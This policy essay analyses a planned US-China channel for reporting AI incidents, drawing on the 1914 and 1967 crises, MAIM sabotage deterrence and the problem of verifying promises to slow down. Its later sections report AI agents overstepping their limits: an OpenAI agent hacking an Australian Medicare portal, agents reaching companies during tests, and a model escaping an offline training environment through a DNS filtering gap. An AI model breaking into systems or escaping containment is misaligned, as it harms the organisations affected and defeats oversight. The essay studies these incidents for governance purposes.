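Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its account of the visit late on the 25th, and the Chinese State Council published its own on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which match almost sentence for sentence.

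| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" because he dislikes the usual name. Berkowitz (2026) noted on 26 September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the White House had announced an agreement between the two sides to use his term. The Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout, so it evidently did not feel bound by this.

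The two governments clearly mean the same technology and differ mostly in what they call it. The difference could still cause some trouble, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. An official who did not want to report an accident with an ordinary AI system could argue that it was not an "SI incident". A short agreed definition would prevent this.

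The difference over November is smaller, since "by November" could allow an earlier meeting, while China promised one in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), also dated 26 September, gives the Chinese version and refers to "the next round", which implies that the New York talks were the first.

The governments said little else about the channel. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear how serious an incident had to be for the channel to be used, or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement on the whole visit was one page long, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). It also included a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already announced military channels of this kind ten months earlier, in November 2025.

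On 28 September The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported a warm official reaction from Beijing. Trump had been less enthusiastic at the September summit, where he said he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent gave his fullest account of the plan on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. He said they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that Trump's meeting with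 Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

A week later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump told the summit that he opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report on the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should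 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue.

This military agreement goes further than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how much further, because Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major military actions". Many uses of AI in war would count as the first but not the second.

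It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that it was still set for that month (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026, "The US–China AI dialogue: what should it discuss next?"). As of 5 December, there was no public report of a session. It may have taken place quietly, or the two governments may count their discussions in Shenzhen as the dialogue, since Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet there to discuss AI risks and communication during incidents.

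By comparison, the Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced it on the 19th (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Governments that publicize a video meeting about tariffs would probably have publicized a formal session on AI too, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that none took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

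By 5 December, 71 days after the White House announced the channel, there was no public sign that it was open. That is not yet late, since the 1963 hotline took almost five months to open after Moscow accepted the idea. But neither government has published a text like the 1963 memorandum. Nor has either said which events should trigger an alert, who would receive it, how soon they would have to respond, or whether the channel will carry text or voice.

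### What counts as an AI incident

Neither government has published a definition of an AI incident. A reasonable one would cover malfunction, theft, misuse and loss of control that could harm another country. In September Bessent told CNBC that he wanted to discuss protocols so that the two sides would share an understanding of the main risks. He mentioned runaway agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own and have escaped their operators' control, and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace. These are examples of loss of control and misuse. He did not mention theft, which would be awkward to report if the country receiving the alert was also the main suspect.

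Bessent also discussed a real case, in which runaway AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI tools. He blamed the management of OpenAI, the company responsible for the agents, and said that AI companies had to answer for what they did.

It is unclear whether Washington should have alerted Beijing to an attack like this. Hugging Face is not a Chinese company, so a rule limited strictly to harm to another country might exclude the case. But agents that can break into one platform may be able to break into others, and people all over the world use Hugging Face. A warning is most useful before anyone knows how far the damage will spread, but that is also when it is hardest to tell whether the event meets the definition.

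With a low threshold, officials would receive many alerts about minor faults and might stop reading them carefully. A high threshold would delay the warning until the other country had noticed the trouble and begun to guess at its cause. Two levels would probably work better, with a routine notice for events that might matter and an urgent alert for those that already threaten the other side.

The 1963 hotline had no definition of "emergency", and that did no obvious harm. Leaders used it when they had something to say. A notification mechanism is more demanding because it requires a government to report its own failures, sometimes before anyone else has discovered them. Without agreed triggers, a government that kept quiet could always say the incident had not seemed serious enough to report.

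The government also has to know about the incident. Under Bessent's idea, as EconoTimes summarized it, each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. In the United States, private companies build and run those models. Johnson heard about the attack on the *Liberty* from his own navy, but an American president might depend on an AI company to discover a loss of control, understand it and report it quickly.

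It is also unclear whether officials should use the AI channel, the defence telephone link or the cybercrime hotline if an AI agent breaks into a military network. Economic officials negotiated the AI channel, while the armed forces are working on their own memorandum. If different officials used different lines, Beijing could receive several accounts of the same event. In June 1967 Washington explained the *Liberty* flight by three routes at once, which helped because the explanations agreed.

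### Designs for a channel that people would use

The most practical proposal in Freeman and McFarland's article comes from Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks. He recommends a text-based hotline that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without replying to it. A duty officer in Beijing could confirm that an alert had arrived while his superiors decided what to say. He would not have to talk to a foreigner or commit his government to anything. Ruhl also thinks a text-only link would be easier to protect from physical damage during a conflict.

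Written alerts with acknowledgements would suit AI incidents well. A written alert can include technical details, such as a model's name or the addresses of affected computers, that a telephone interpreter could easily get wrong. An acknowledgement would confirm that the message had arrived, but it would not make anyone act on it. In 2016 the crew of the Chinese ship acknowledged the American radio messages about the drone and still kept it, at least for the time being.

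The person who receives the alert needs to understand it. A duty officer who knows about missiles and ships may not be able to tell a dangerous loss of control from an ordinary software fault, so each side would need AI specialists on call with the authority to wake somebody senior. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described on 10 November could help, because people who have compared their tests are more likely to mean the same thing by a "serious" result.

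*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. The article, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, appeared on 25 September, when the summit seemed to have ended without a formal agreement on AI. The White House announced one that night. The argument also applies to the agreement, because a channel that officials open only in a crisis will connect people who have never dealt with each other. Operators tested the 1963 hotline every hour. Officials on an AI channel could similarly send regular test messages and practise with invented incidents.

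Freeman and McFarland are more concerned with maintaining contact when relations are bad, since China often suspends military talks during a crisis. They suggest quiet, regular meetings between named officials, modeled on the American and Chinese talks that began in the 1950s, when neither government recognized the other. Those talks may have been little more than "structured shouting matches", but they continued until Henry Kissinger went to Beijing in 1971. Freeman and McFarland also want a non-political coordinator attached to the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, who would stay in post when administrations change.

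They would also support unofficial contacts, because the Pentagon learned through them in 2020 what Chinese officers feared. Both authors used to work at the US Institute of Peace, which took part in such exchanges until it closed, so they are not neutral on this point. The example is still a good one, because Milley might not have known what reassurance to offer if nobody had told him about the fear.

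For now the AI dialogue depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the September agreements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The aim is sensible, but an institution needs staff and a timetable, and nobody has announced either.

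### Doubts about the channel and calls for wider talks

The record of unanswered calls is the strongest reason for scepticism. An AI alert would differ from most of those calls because the caller would often be admitting a mistake and giving the other side information it needs to protect itself. Judging by 2020, China might well accept such a call. Whether it would make one is less certain, given what Wu Riqiang wrote about secrecy, and American officials might also hesitate to tell a competitor what their best systems had done.

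Chinese commentators have a different doubt. A China Daily editorial of 12 November, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) ("US–China dialogue and cooperation on AI helps to control risks"), welcomed the talks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by proposing cooperation while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Four days later the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on AI chips again. On 20 November Bessent defended the American lead in AI as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between competing with China in AI and the agreement on military decisions.

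He has a point, since rivals can have a common interest in avoiding accidents, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963. But the competition gives each side reason to distrust the other's alerts. Chinese officials could see an American warning about one of their models as a pretext for more export controls, and American officials could suspect that a Chinese report had left out the most useful details.

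Others think the channel is a good start but covers too little. Abiri, writing in Caixin, argues that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods comes close to this but imposes no duty on anyone.

A more ambitious aim would be to limit development itself. In the weeks before the September summit, several prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter regulation, and some wanted to slow AI development. Trump refused, arguing that this would help China catch up. Bessent held that the companies could slow down whenever they liked.

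Trump's objection is strongest against a slowdown by the United States alone. If China accepted the same limit, American companies would not fall behind Chinese ones by observing it. But each government would have to trust the other to keep to the limit in data centres it could not inspect, which is the kind of commitment problem Fearon described. An incident channel would not solve this problem, because a government secretly breaking the agreement would have no reason to report the breach.

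## Why some messages worked and others did not

In 1914 and 1967, messages tended to work when they arrived in time, reflected what the sender's government would really do, gave the recipient some reason to believe them, and promised only what the sender could deliver. The table compares the main messages from both crises on these four points.

| Message | In time? | Did it represent the government? | Reason to believe it? | Could the sender deliver? | Result |
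|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser–Tsar telegrams, 1914 | Yes on 29 July, probably not on 30 July | Partly; the German ambassador and the Russian generals contradicted them | Little; neither man could check the other's promises | No; Wilhelm did not control Vienna, and Nicholas gave way to his advisers | Russia's general mobilization order withdrawn for less than a day |
| Grey's proposals, 1914 | Often late, because Berlin held them back | Yes on mediation; the cabinet was undecided about fighting | Some; his warning of 29 July alarmed Bethmann Hollweg | Not unless Berlin put pressure on Vienna | About a day of German pressure on Austria-Hungary |
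| George V's telegram, 1914 | Yes | Yes; Grey drafted it | Yes; Britain had nothing to gain from a false denial | He promised nothing | Wilhelm gave up hope of British neutrality |
| USS *Liberty* message, 1967 | Yes, though the aircraft had already turned back | Yes; American diplomats gave the same account | Yes; Soviet ships could watch the carriers | Yes; Johnson commanded the aircraft | Kosygin passed the explanation to Nasser |
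| Exchange of 10 June 1967 | Yes | Yes for Johnson, probably for Kosygin | Some; each relied on an ally's reports | Only if Israel stopped | Kosygin stopped repeating his threat as the fighting ended |

The speed of a message mattered less than whether its sender could do what he offered. Johnson could recall his own aircraft. Wilhelm's telegram of 29 July arrived in time, but he could not recall the Austrian army, and the telegram had only a brief effect.

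George V's telegram and Johnson's message about the *Liberty* did well on every point, but their senders also had the easiest tasks. George corrected a mistake about what Britain had offered, and Johnson explained why some aircraft had taken off. Neither asked the recipient to give up anything he could otherwise have had. Grey asked Austria-Hungary to limit a war it badly wanted, and better wording or a faster wire would hardly have made that attractive. So some of the difference between the rows comes from how much each sender asked for.

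A message can also get its point across fully without helping to keep the peace. George V's telegram cleared up a misunderstanding, which ended the pause in the German advance.

### How far a reassurance should change an estimate

A worked example shows why it matters so much whether the recipient can check a message. All the figures in it are invented.

A government puts the chance that its rival is preparing to attack at 30%. The rival then sends a reassurance. A peaceful rival would send one 95% of the time, and a hostile rival, hoping to gain surprise, would send one 90% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new estimate:

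chance of attack after the reassurance = (0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.27 ÷ 0.935 ≈ 29%

In 1,000 such crises, 300 rivals would be hostile and preparing to attack, and 270 of them would send a reassurance. The other 700 would be peaceful, and 665 of them would send one. Hostile rivals would therefore send 270 of the 935 reassurances, or about 29%. The government learns almost nothing from a reassurance, because hostile and peaceful rivals send them at nearly the same rate.

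Now suppose the government can check the message, as the Soviet navy could check where the American carriers were. A peaceful rival always passes the check, and a hostile one passes only 10% of the time:

chance of attack after a successful check = (0.27 × 0.10) ÷ (0.27 × 0.10 + 0.665) = 0.027 ÷ 0.692 ≈ 4%

The wording of the reassurance and the speed of the line are the same in both cases. The estimate falls because most hostile rivals fail the check.

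Honest senders also make mistakes. If a peaceful rival fails the check 10% of the time, perhaps because an official got a detail wrong, passing it still lowers the estimate from 29% to about 4%, but failing it raises the estimate to about 79%. Something like this happened to Nicholas when he wrote that his military measures "were decided five days ago". Wilhelm compared this with Nicholas's earlier appeal for help and took it as proof of bad faith. Johnson ran the same risk on 10 June. Miller quotes Kosygin complaining that Johnson's information about Israel "is not borne out", and thinks that a president who seemed either uninformed or dishonest was unlikely to build confidence.

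Silence is also evidence of a rival's intentions. In the example, 10% of hostile rivals and 5% of peaceful ones send nothing, so a government that hears nothing should raise its estimate of the chance that its rival is hostile from 30% to about 46%. The estimate rises only because peaceful rivals stay silent less often than hostile ones. If a government often ignores calls whatever its plans, as Beijing has done, its silence is much harder to interpret.

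A frightened recipient needs stronger evidence. Wilhelm, for example, decided on 30 July that three powers were plotting a war of destruction against Germany. If a government starts out 80% sure that the other side plans to attack, instead of 30%, the plain reassurance lowers that only to 79%. Even the successful check leaves it at 27%, and few generals would stand their armies down at that level of risk.

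A weakness of the arithmetic is that it treats the rival's intentions as fixed and merely hidden. Nicholas changed his mind about general mobilization at least twice in two days, and the Politburo may not have settled on 10 June what it would do if Israel kept advancing. Nobody could have checked those intentions, or what Nicholas would have done if his talks with Austria-Hungary had failed, because the leaders themselves did not know yet.

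### Would a hotline have prevented war in 1914?

In *How words could have prevented WWI*, the political scientist Graham Allison (2014) writes that Wilhelm and Nicholas outlined an agreement that would have resolved the crisis on terms both could accept, but the telegrams do not support this. Nicholas proposed the only settlement in them, arbitration at the Hague, and Wilhelm ignored it. Neither man mentioned the Halt in Belgrade, although that plan probably had the best chance of suiting both.

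There is a better case for a hotline between Berlin and St Petersburg. It would have spared the two monarchs their crossed telegrams, and Wilhelm could have asked at once what Nicholas meant about the five days. He might also have repeated his success of 29 July, since an earlier message the next day might have kept Nicholas firm against Sazonov for longer.

On the morning of 30 July 1914, Wilhelm was writing angry notes in the margin of the Tsar's telegram. The answer he sent was calmer because Bethmann Hollweg had prepared it. If Wilhelm had had a hotline terminal nearby, he might have sent the Tsar those notes instead.

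A line between Berlin and Vienna would arguably have been more useful, even though the two were allies. On the morning of 28 July, before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, Wilhelm could have told Franz Joseph directly that he no longer saw a reason for war. Bethmann Hollweg could not have altered the message or held it back until night.

However, Wilhelm could already telegraph other monarchs whenever he liked, and he chose to go through his ministers. A hotline would not have made him doubt them. Žukas thinks Wilhelm had lost meaningful control of the crisis by the time he returned to Berlin on 27 July.

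The argument that a hotline would not have helped in 1914 rests mostly on what the governments wanted. Ministers in Vienna wanted a local war with Serbia, and ministers in Berlin accepted the risk that it would spread. Vienna was not acting on a misunderstanding that a hotline could have cleared up. Faster communication might even have made the clash come sooner, since Russia would have learned earlier that Austria-Hungary would not stop.

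Mobilization also made the crisis harder to resolve, because the German generals would have lost a day against Russia for each day they waited. A hotline makes it quicker to ask for a delay, but it would not have changed that. Some leaders also thought that war now would be better than war later. According to a review for H-Diplo | ISSF, the historian Marc Trachtenberg finds this thinking among Russian and French leaders as well as German ones. If he is right, reassurances about the present would not have addressed each side's fear of what the other would be able to do in a few years.

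A hotline might have won a day or two at most around 30 July. The time would have been valuable because Bethmann Hollweg had finally begun to press Vienna and Grey was about to propose his four-power guarantee. If Russia had still been only partly mobilized, Berlin would have had less reason to send its ultimatum and more reason to answer Grey. But Vienna would still have had to agree, which would probably have taken a German threat to withdraw support. Bethmann Hollweg never made that threat, and there is no reason to think a faster line would have changed his mind, so war might well have come anyway, a little later.

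The statesmen involved are poor witnesses on this question, because those who fail to prevent a war have an obvious reason to decide later that nobody could have. Project Syndicate (2014) recalls that Bethmann Hollweg came to regard the war as inevitable, perhaps to clear himself, and that Grey came to think "no human individual could have prevented it". In 1915, however, Grey had blamed Germany's refusal of his proposed conference.

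### Did the hotline keep the peace in 1967?

The United States and the Soviet Union had strong reasons to stay out of the Six-Day War even without the hotline, so Johnson's and Kosygin's later praise for it does not show that it kept them out. Their forces were not fighting each other, and both governments feared nuclear war. Neither had a mobilization timetable like Germany's in 1914, so each could wait a few hours to see what happened without giving the other a decisive advantage.

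They also had other channels. Without the hotline, Rusk's telegram would still have reached Gromyko on the first day, and the ambassadors in New York would still have negotiated the cease-fire. Kosygin would have heard about the *Liberty* aircraft later, through his embassy in Washington, but he would have been unlikely to risk a nuclear war in the meantime over eight aircraft that had already turned round.

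The charge against American carrier pilots is a better example of something the hotline changed. Moscow dropped it only after Johnson complained to Kosygin personally. This made the rumour less dangerous, which was useful but a much smaller achievement than keeping the peace.

Specialists disagree about whether the hotline helped on 10 June. Desmond Ball thought that the exchange of concern and reassurance may have prevented a confrontation, whereas Miller writes that the hotline "at one critical moment, intensified the crisis". Miller is describing the threat made that morning, and Ball is describing the answers to it. Miller also gives some of the credit to Israel's readiness to stop once it held the Golan Heights.

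So the superpowers made some use of the hotline in June 1967 but probably did not depend on it. Without it, they would very probably still have stayed out of the war, with more hours of uncertainty and perhaps one fewer ultimatum. Miller calls the hotline an insurance policy, and insurance is worth having even when it turns out not to be needed.

### What two crises can prove

The 1914 and 1967 crises differ in far too many ways for the channel to explain why only the first ended in a world war. In 1914 alliances tied five great powers together, armies followed timetables and nobody had nuclear weapons. Leaders also had a direct channel in both crises, since Wilhelm and Nicholas exchanged telegrams.

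The telegram of 29 July shows that a leader's personal message can affect a mobilization, but the failure of the whole exchange shows that friendly leaders with a direct channel can still end up at war. Kosygin's ultimatum shows that leaders can also use a hotline to threaten. Two cases are too few to show how often any of these things happens.

Comparing messages within one crisis is more informative than comparing across crises, because more stays the same. Johnson and Kosygin used the same machines on 8 and 10 June 1967, with much the same advisers. On 8 June Johnson explained why his own aircraft were flying to the *Liberty*, and Kosygin accepted the explanation at once. On 10 June Johnson was vouching for Israel, and Kosygin disputed what he wrote. This supports the idea that equipment matters less than whether the sender controls the forces he describes and whether the recipient can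 check what he says, though the stakes were also higher on the second day.

Wider research on hotlines is of limited help. Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes in which Washington or Moscow used the line during the Cold War, but scholars can easily obtain only the messages of June 1967. When they published in 2017, they had found no earlier scholarly study of the hotline's role in any crisis. Founders Pledge's *Call me, maybe?*, an investigation for charitable donors, reports "high uncertainty" about whether hotlines work and little empirical evidence either way.

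Other episodes suggest that the threat of 10 June was not an isolated case. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger and his aide Alexander Haig drafted a hotline message to Moscow, in Kissinger's words, "to keep up the pressure". Jimmy Carter claimed that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan he used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency. Miller, who collects both examples, also points out that clarity is not always welcome in a crisis, because a vague position can let a leader back down without embarrassment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* treats coercion and refusal to respond as dangers to crisis channels, alongside technical dangers such as cyberattacks and deepfakes.

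A hotline message can work without trust if the recipient can check it. Kosygin did not need to trust Johnson about the carriers, because he could ask his own captains. The claim that hotlines "only work if both sides trust the person on the other end", which Miller quotes from another analysis, therefore goes too far. It is truer of promises about the future, which nobody can check in time.

The surviving evidence is also skewed. If a quiet message settles a dispute early, the dispute may never become a crisis that historians study, so the successes of direct channels could be under-recorded. But governments choose which messages to release and may prefer those that make their leaders look wise. Participants' memories are not a reliable substitute. Robert McNamara later summed up Kosygin's message of 10 June as "if you want war, you will get war", but the actual text was much less blunt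 and ended by asking for Johnson's views.

Governments that set up hotlines may already be more anxious than others to avoid war, as Washington and Moscow were after the Cuban missile crisis. Comparing how often wars break out between countries with and without hotlines could therefore make the lines look effective even if they did nothing. Simulated crises would avoid this problem because researchers could randomly assign which teams had a working channel. Players face no real danger, so the results would need careful handling, but they could at least show whether a channel made similar people more or less likely to escalate.

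## What a direct channel could do in a crisis over AI projects

Governments may depend on AI companies to report accidents, and the companies can be slow to do so. This makes a direct channel less useful even for explaining an accident, which should be the easiest case. Two governments would find it much harder to reassure each other if one feared that the other's AI project was about to gain a permanent lead.

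### An agent breaks into another country's systems

In June 2026 an OpenAI AI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and it was researching medical spending for OpenAI. After failing to get non-public data from one health institute, it hacked the portal, which is run by another agency, Services Australia.

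| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |
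| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI took about 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to write to anyone in Australia. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A hotline between the two countries' leaders could not have helped until OpenAI told Washington. If OpenAI had told Washington on 12 August, the day it noticed the breach, and Washington had called Canberra the same day, the prime minister's office would have known 38 days sooner.

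Personal contact did not help either. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post relaying Guardian reporting, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect Washington. If the portal had been Chinese, investigators in Beijing might have found a skilled intruder working from American computers and concluded that American intelligence was after medical data. To correct that mistake, Washington would tell Beijing which company was responsible, when the AI agent had broken in, which computers it had used and what weakness it had exploited. Washington would add that nobody in the American government had ordered the break-in.

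Beijing could check most of these details against its own records and see whether the intrusion had stopped. It could not verify the last point, since a government caught spying might also blame a runaway agent. But spies rarely tell a victim how they got in, so a warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is good evidence of an accident. The same explanation is much less convincing after the victim has complained.

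This message would resemble Johnson's about the *Liberty*, or the warning of a stray missile that the CIA's analysts imagined in 1961. But Johnson knew where his aircraft were, whereas in the Australian case OpenAI had to search billions of old runs to find out what its agent had done. Victims may not notice what an agent has done, either. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI again pauses frontier model training"), agents from Anthropic, another American developer, reached two companies during safety tests, and the companies learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

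The more often AI agents escape by accident, the more plausibly a government that sent one on purpose can claim that it escaped.

Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, accept that neither country has a well-developed system for companies to report incidents, and that this could cause confusion between them. They still want the two governments to start on a channel now, because AI risks are growing quickly and mature reporting systems may take too long to develop. That seems right, since governments can build both at once, but leaders will often have no information to send until companies are required to report promptly.

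### A rival close to a decisive lead

Suppose Chinese intelligence believes an American company is months away from a system that would let the United States dominate every other country. American intelligence might believe the same about a Chinese company. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure other countries, treats it as deeply uncertain whether such a lead is technically possible. Even so, a government might fear for its survival and consider sabotage.

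In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former head of Google Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose turning this temptation into a form of deterrence. They expect that if any state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was complete, and that no state would try, knowing this. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres and finally to wider hostilities.

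The proposal depends heavily on communication. Each government has to understand the escalation ladder in advance and know that the other is prepared to escalate, or it may mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. Governments also have to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. Leaders could use a direct channel to state a red line privately, to ask about a suspicious project, or to explain that an attack was limited and would go no further.

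A warning of sabotage would resemble Kosygin's threat of 10 June 1967. Johnson could answer that threat because both men could soon see whether the fighting was ending. Leaders in an AI crisis might have nothing as visible to check.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the red lines are too vague to support deterrence. Hendrycks has suggested drawing one at thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. MIRI thinks this leaves almost no margin, because a developer could switch very quickly from a permitted use, such as writing software, to a forbidden one. A developer could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack.

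Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat works only if the state can detect a violation, and it cannot reliably detect one without inspections.

Sabotage may also do too little damage to deter a state. Developers can go back to a copy of a model saved before an attack, and MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. A state that expects to win everything may accept a delay. To threaten more than a delay, its rival would have to threaten wider attacks, which carry a greater risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better computer security would also lead to such threats, because a rival that could no longer hack a project would have to threaten it with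 missiles.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that it is rushing to build superintelligence, and attacks. China was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. If Washington had first asked about the chips over a direct channel, Beijing might have prevented the attack by showing what they were for. A denial alone would not be enough, since Beijing would also deny a real attempt to build superintelligence.

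The fear of being too late makes all this worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In its nuclear model, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*

where *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of acting. Let *I* be 1 and *D* be 100. With an even chance of disarming the enemy, the prize has to exceed 102. With a 10% chance it has to exceed 910, so a secure means of retaliation makes waiting the sensible choice.

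The paper's model of an AI race has no such retaliation. The winner dominates everyone else, and if the winner loses control of its system, the loser suffers too, so waiting is no longer safe. The German generals of 1914 thought about Russian mobilization in much the same way. The model's assumption that the winner takes everything may well be false, but leaders who believed it would act on it.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends MAIM by arguing that the race toward superintelligence gives states reasons for conflict with or without the doctrine. This is a fair answer to critics who blame MAIM for the danger, but it does not address MIRI's point about what a state can see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default but expresses considerable uncertainty about how stable they would be.

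### Checking a promise to slow down

The government under suspicion would probably send a promise to slow its AI project. An honest government would do this to avoid sabotage, and a dishonest one would have even more reason to, because a rival that believed the promise would relax and leave the project undisturbed. Since both would send the same words, the rival couldn't tell from the promise alone whether it was sincere, as with the unchecked reassurance in the invented example earlier.

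A promise to slow an AI project would resemble the Tsar's "solemn word" of 31 July 1914, which left the Russian army free to keep assembling. The project could likewise keep its chips, staff and plans during the slowdown and resume quickly.

To make the promise believable, the government would have to let its rival check compliance. A rival can fairly easily track chip sales, photograph data centres from space and estimate how much electricity they use. But it can't tell from outside what the chips are doing, because the same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors could find out from inside the building or from the developer's records, but the developer would worry about what else they learned.

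Counting chips also misses better methods. AI Frontiers cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it needed far less money and infrastructure than American models. MIRI would put the limits much earlier, on advanced chip production or on how much computing power a developer may gather in one place. Rivals could monitor such limits more easily, but the limits would also delay useful AI.

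In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues discussed whether AI systems could inspect a project and confirm that it stayed within its limits without revealing its secrets, an idea they called "speculative". AI Frontiers objected that such tools did not yet exist and might come too late. In late 2026 the United States and China still had no agreed way to inspect each other's AI training.

The checks introduced in 2026 are national and mostly voluntary. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an American executive order of June 2026 that encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release. This access can give Washington, but not Beijing, some information about an American model. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models.

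According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. If rivals did the same, developers could use it to compare their progress, though any of them could hide a model by leaving it out.

Governments may not discuss limits of this kind soon. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the talks remain an exchange of technical practices, with red lines considered only after the two sides have built some trust. This is probably realistic, but it leaves the most dangerous of these crises without a remedy for now.

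### A developer announces a pause

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model was working on a search task in a training environment that was supposed to be offline. It found a way to reach a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped that training run the same day. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. The pause lasted until 1 October.

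IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further.

Altman had already made a more general promise to governments. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his speech on 23 September, two days before OpenAI announced the pause.

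A foreign government could have confirmed very little of this. 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today) reported that ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for other companies ran as normal, so OpenAI's data centres would have stayed busy. An outsider watching their electricity use could hardly have told a paused training run from ordinary changes in demand. When OpenAI announced the pause, less than a week of it remained, too short a time to show up clearly in the dates of later products. An earlier pause was even harder to check. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, described two weeks without reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, on the company's latest models, but it did so in the past tense.

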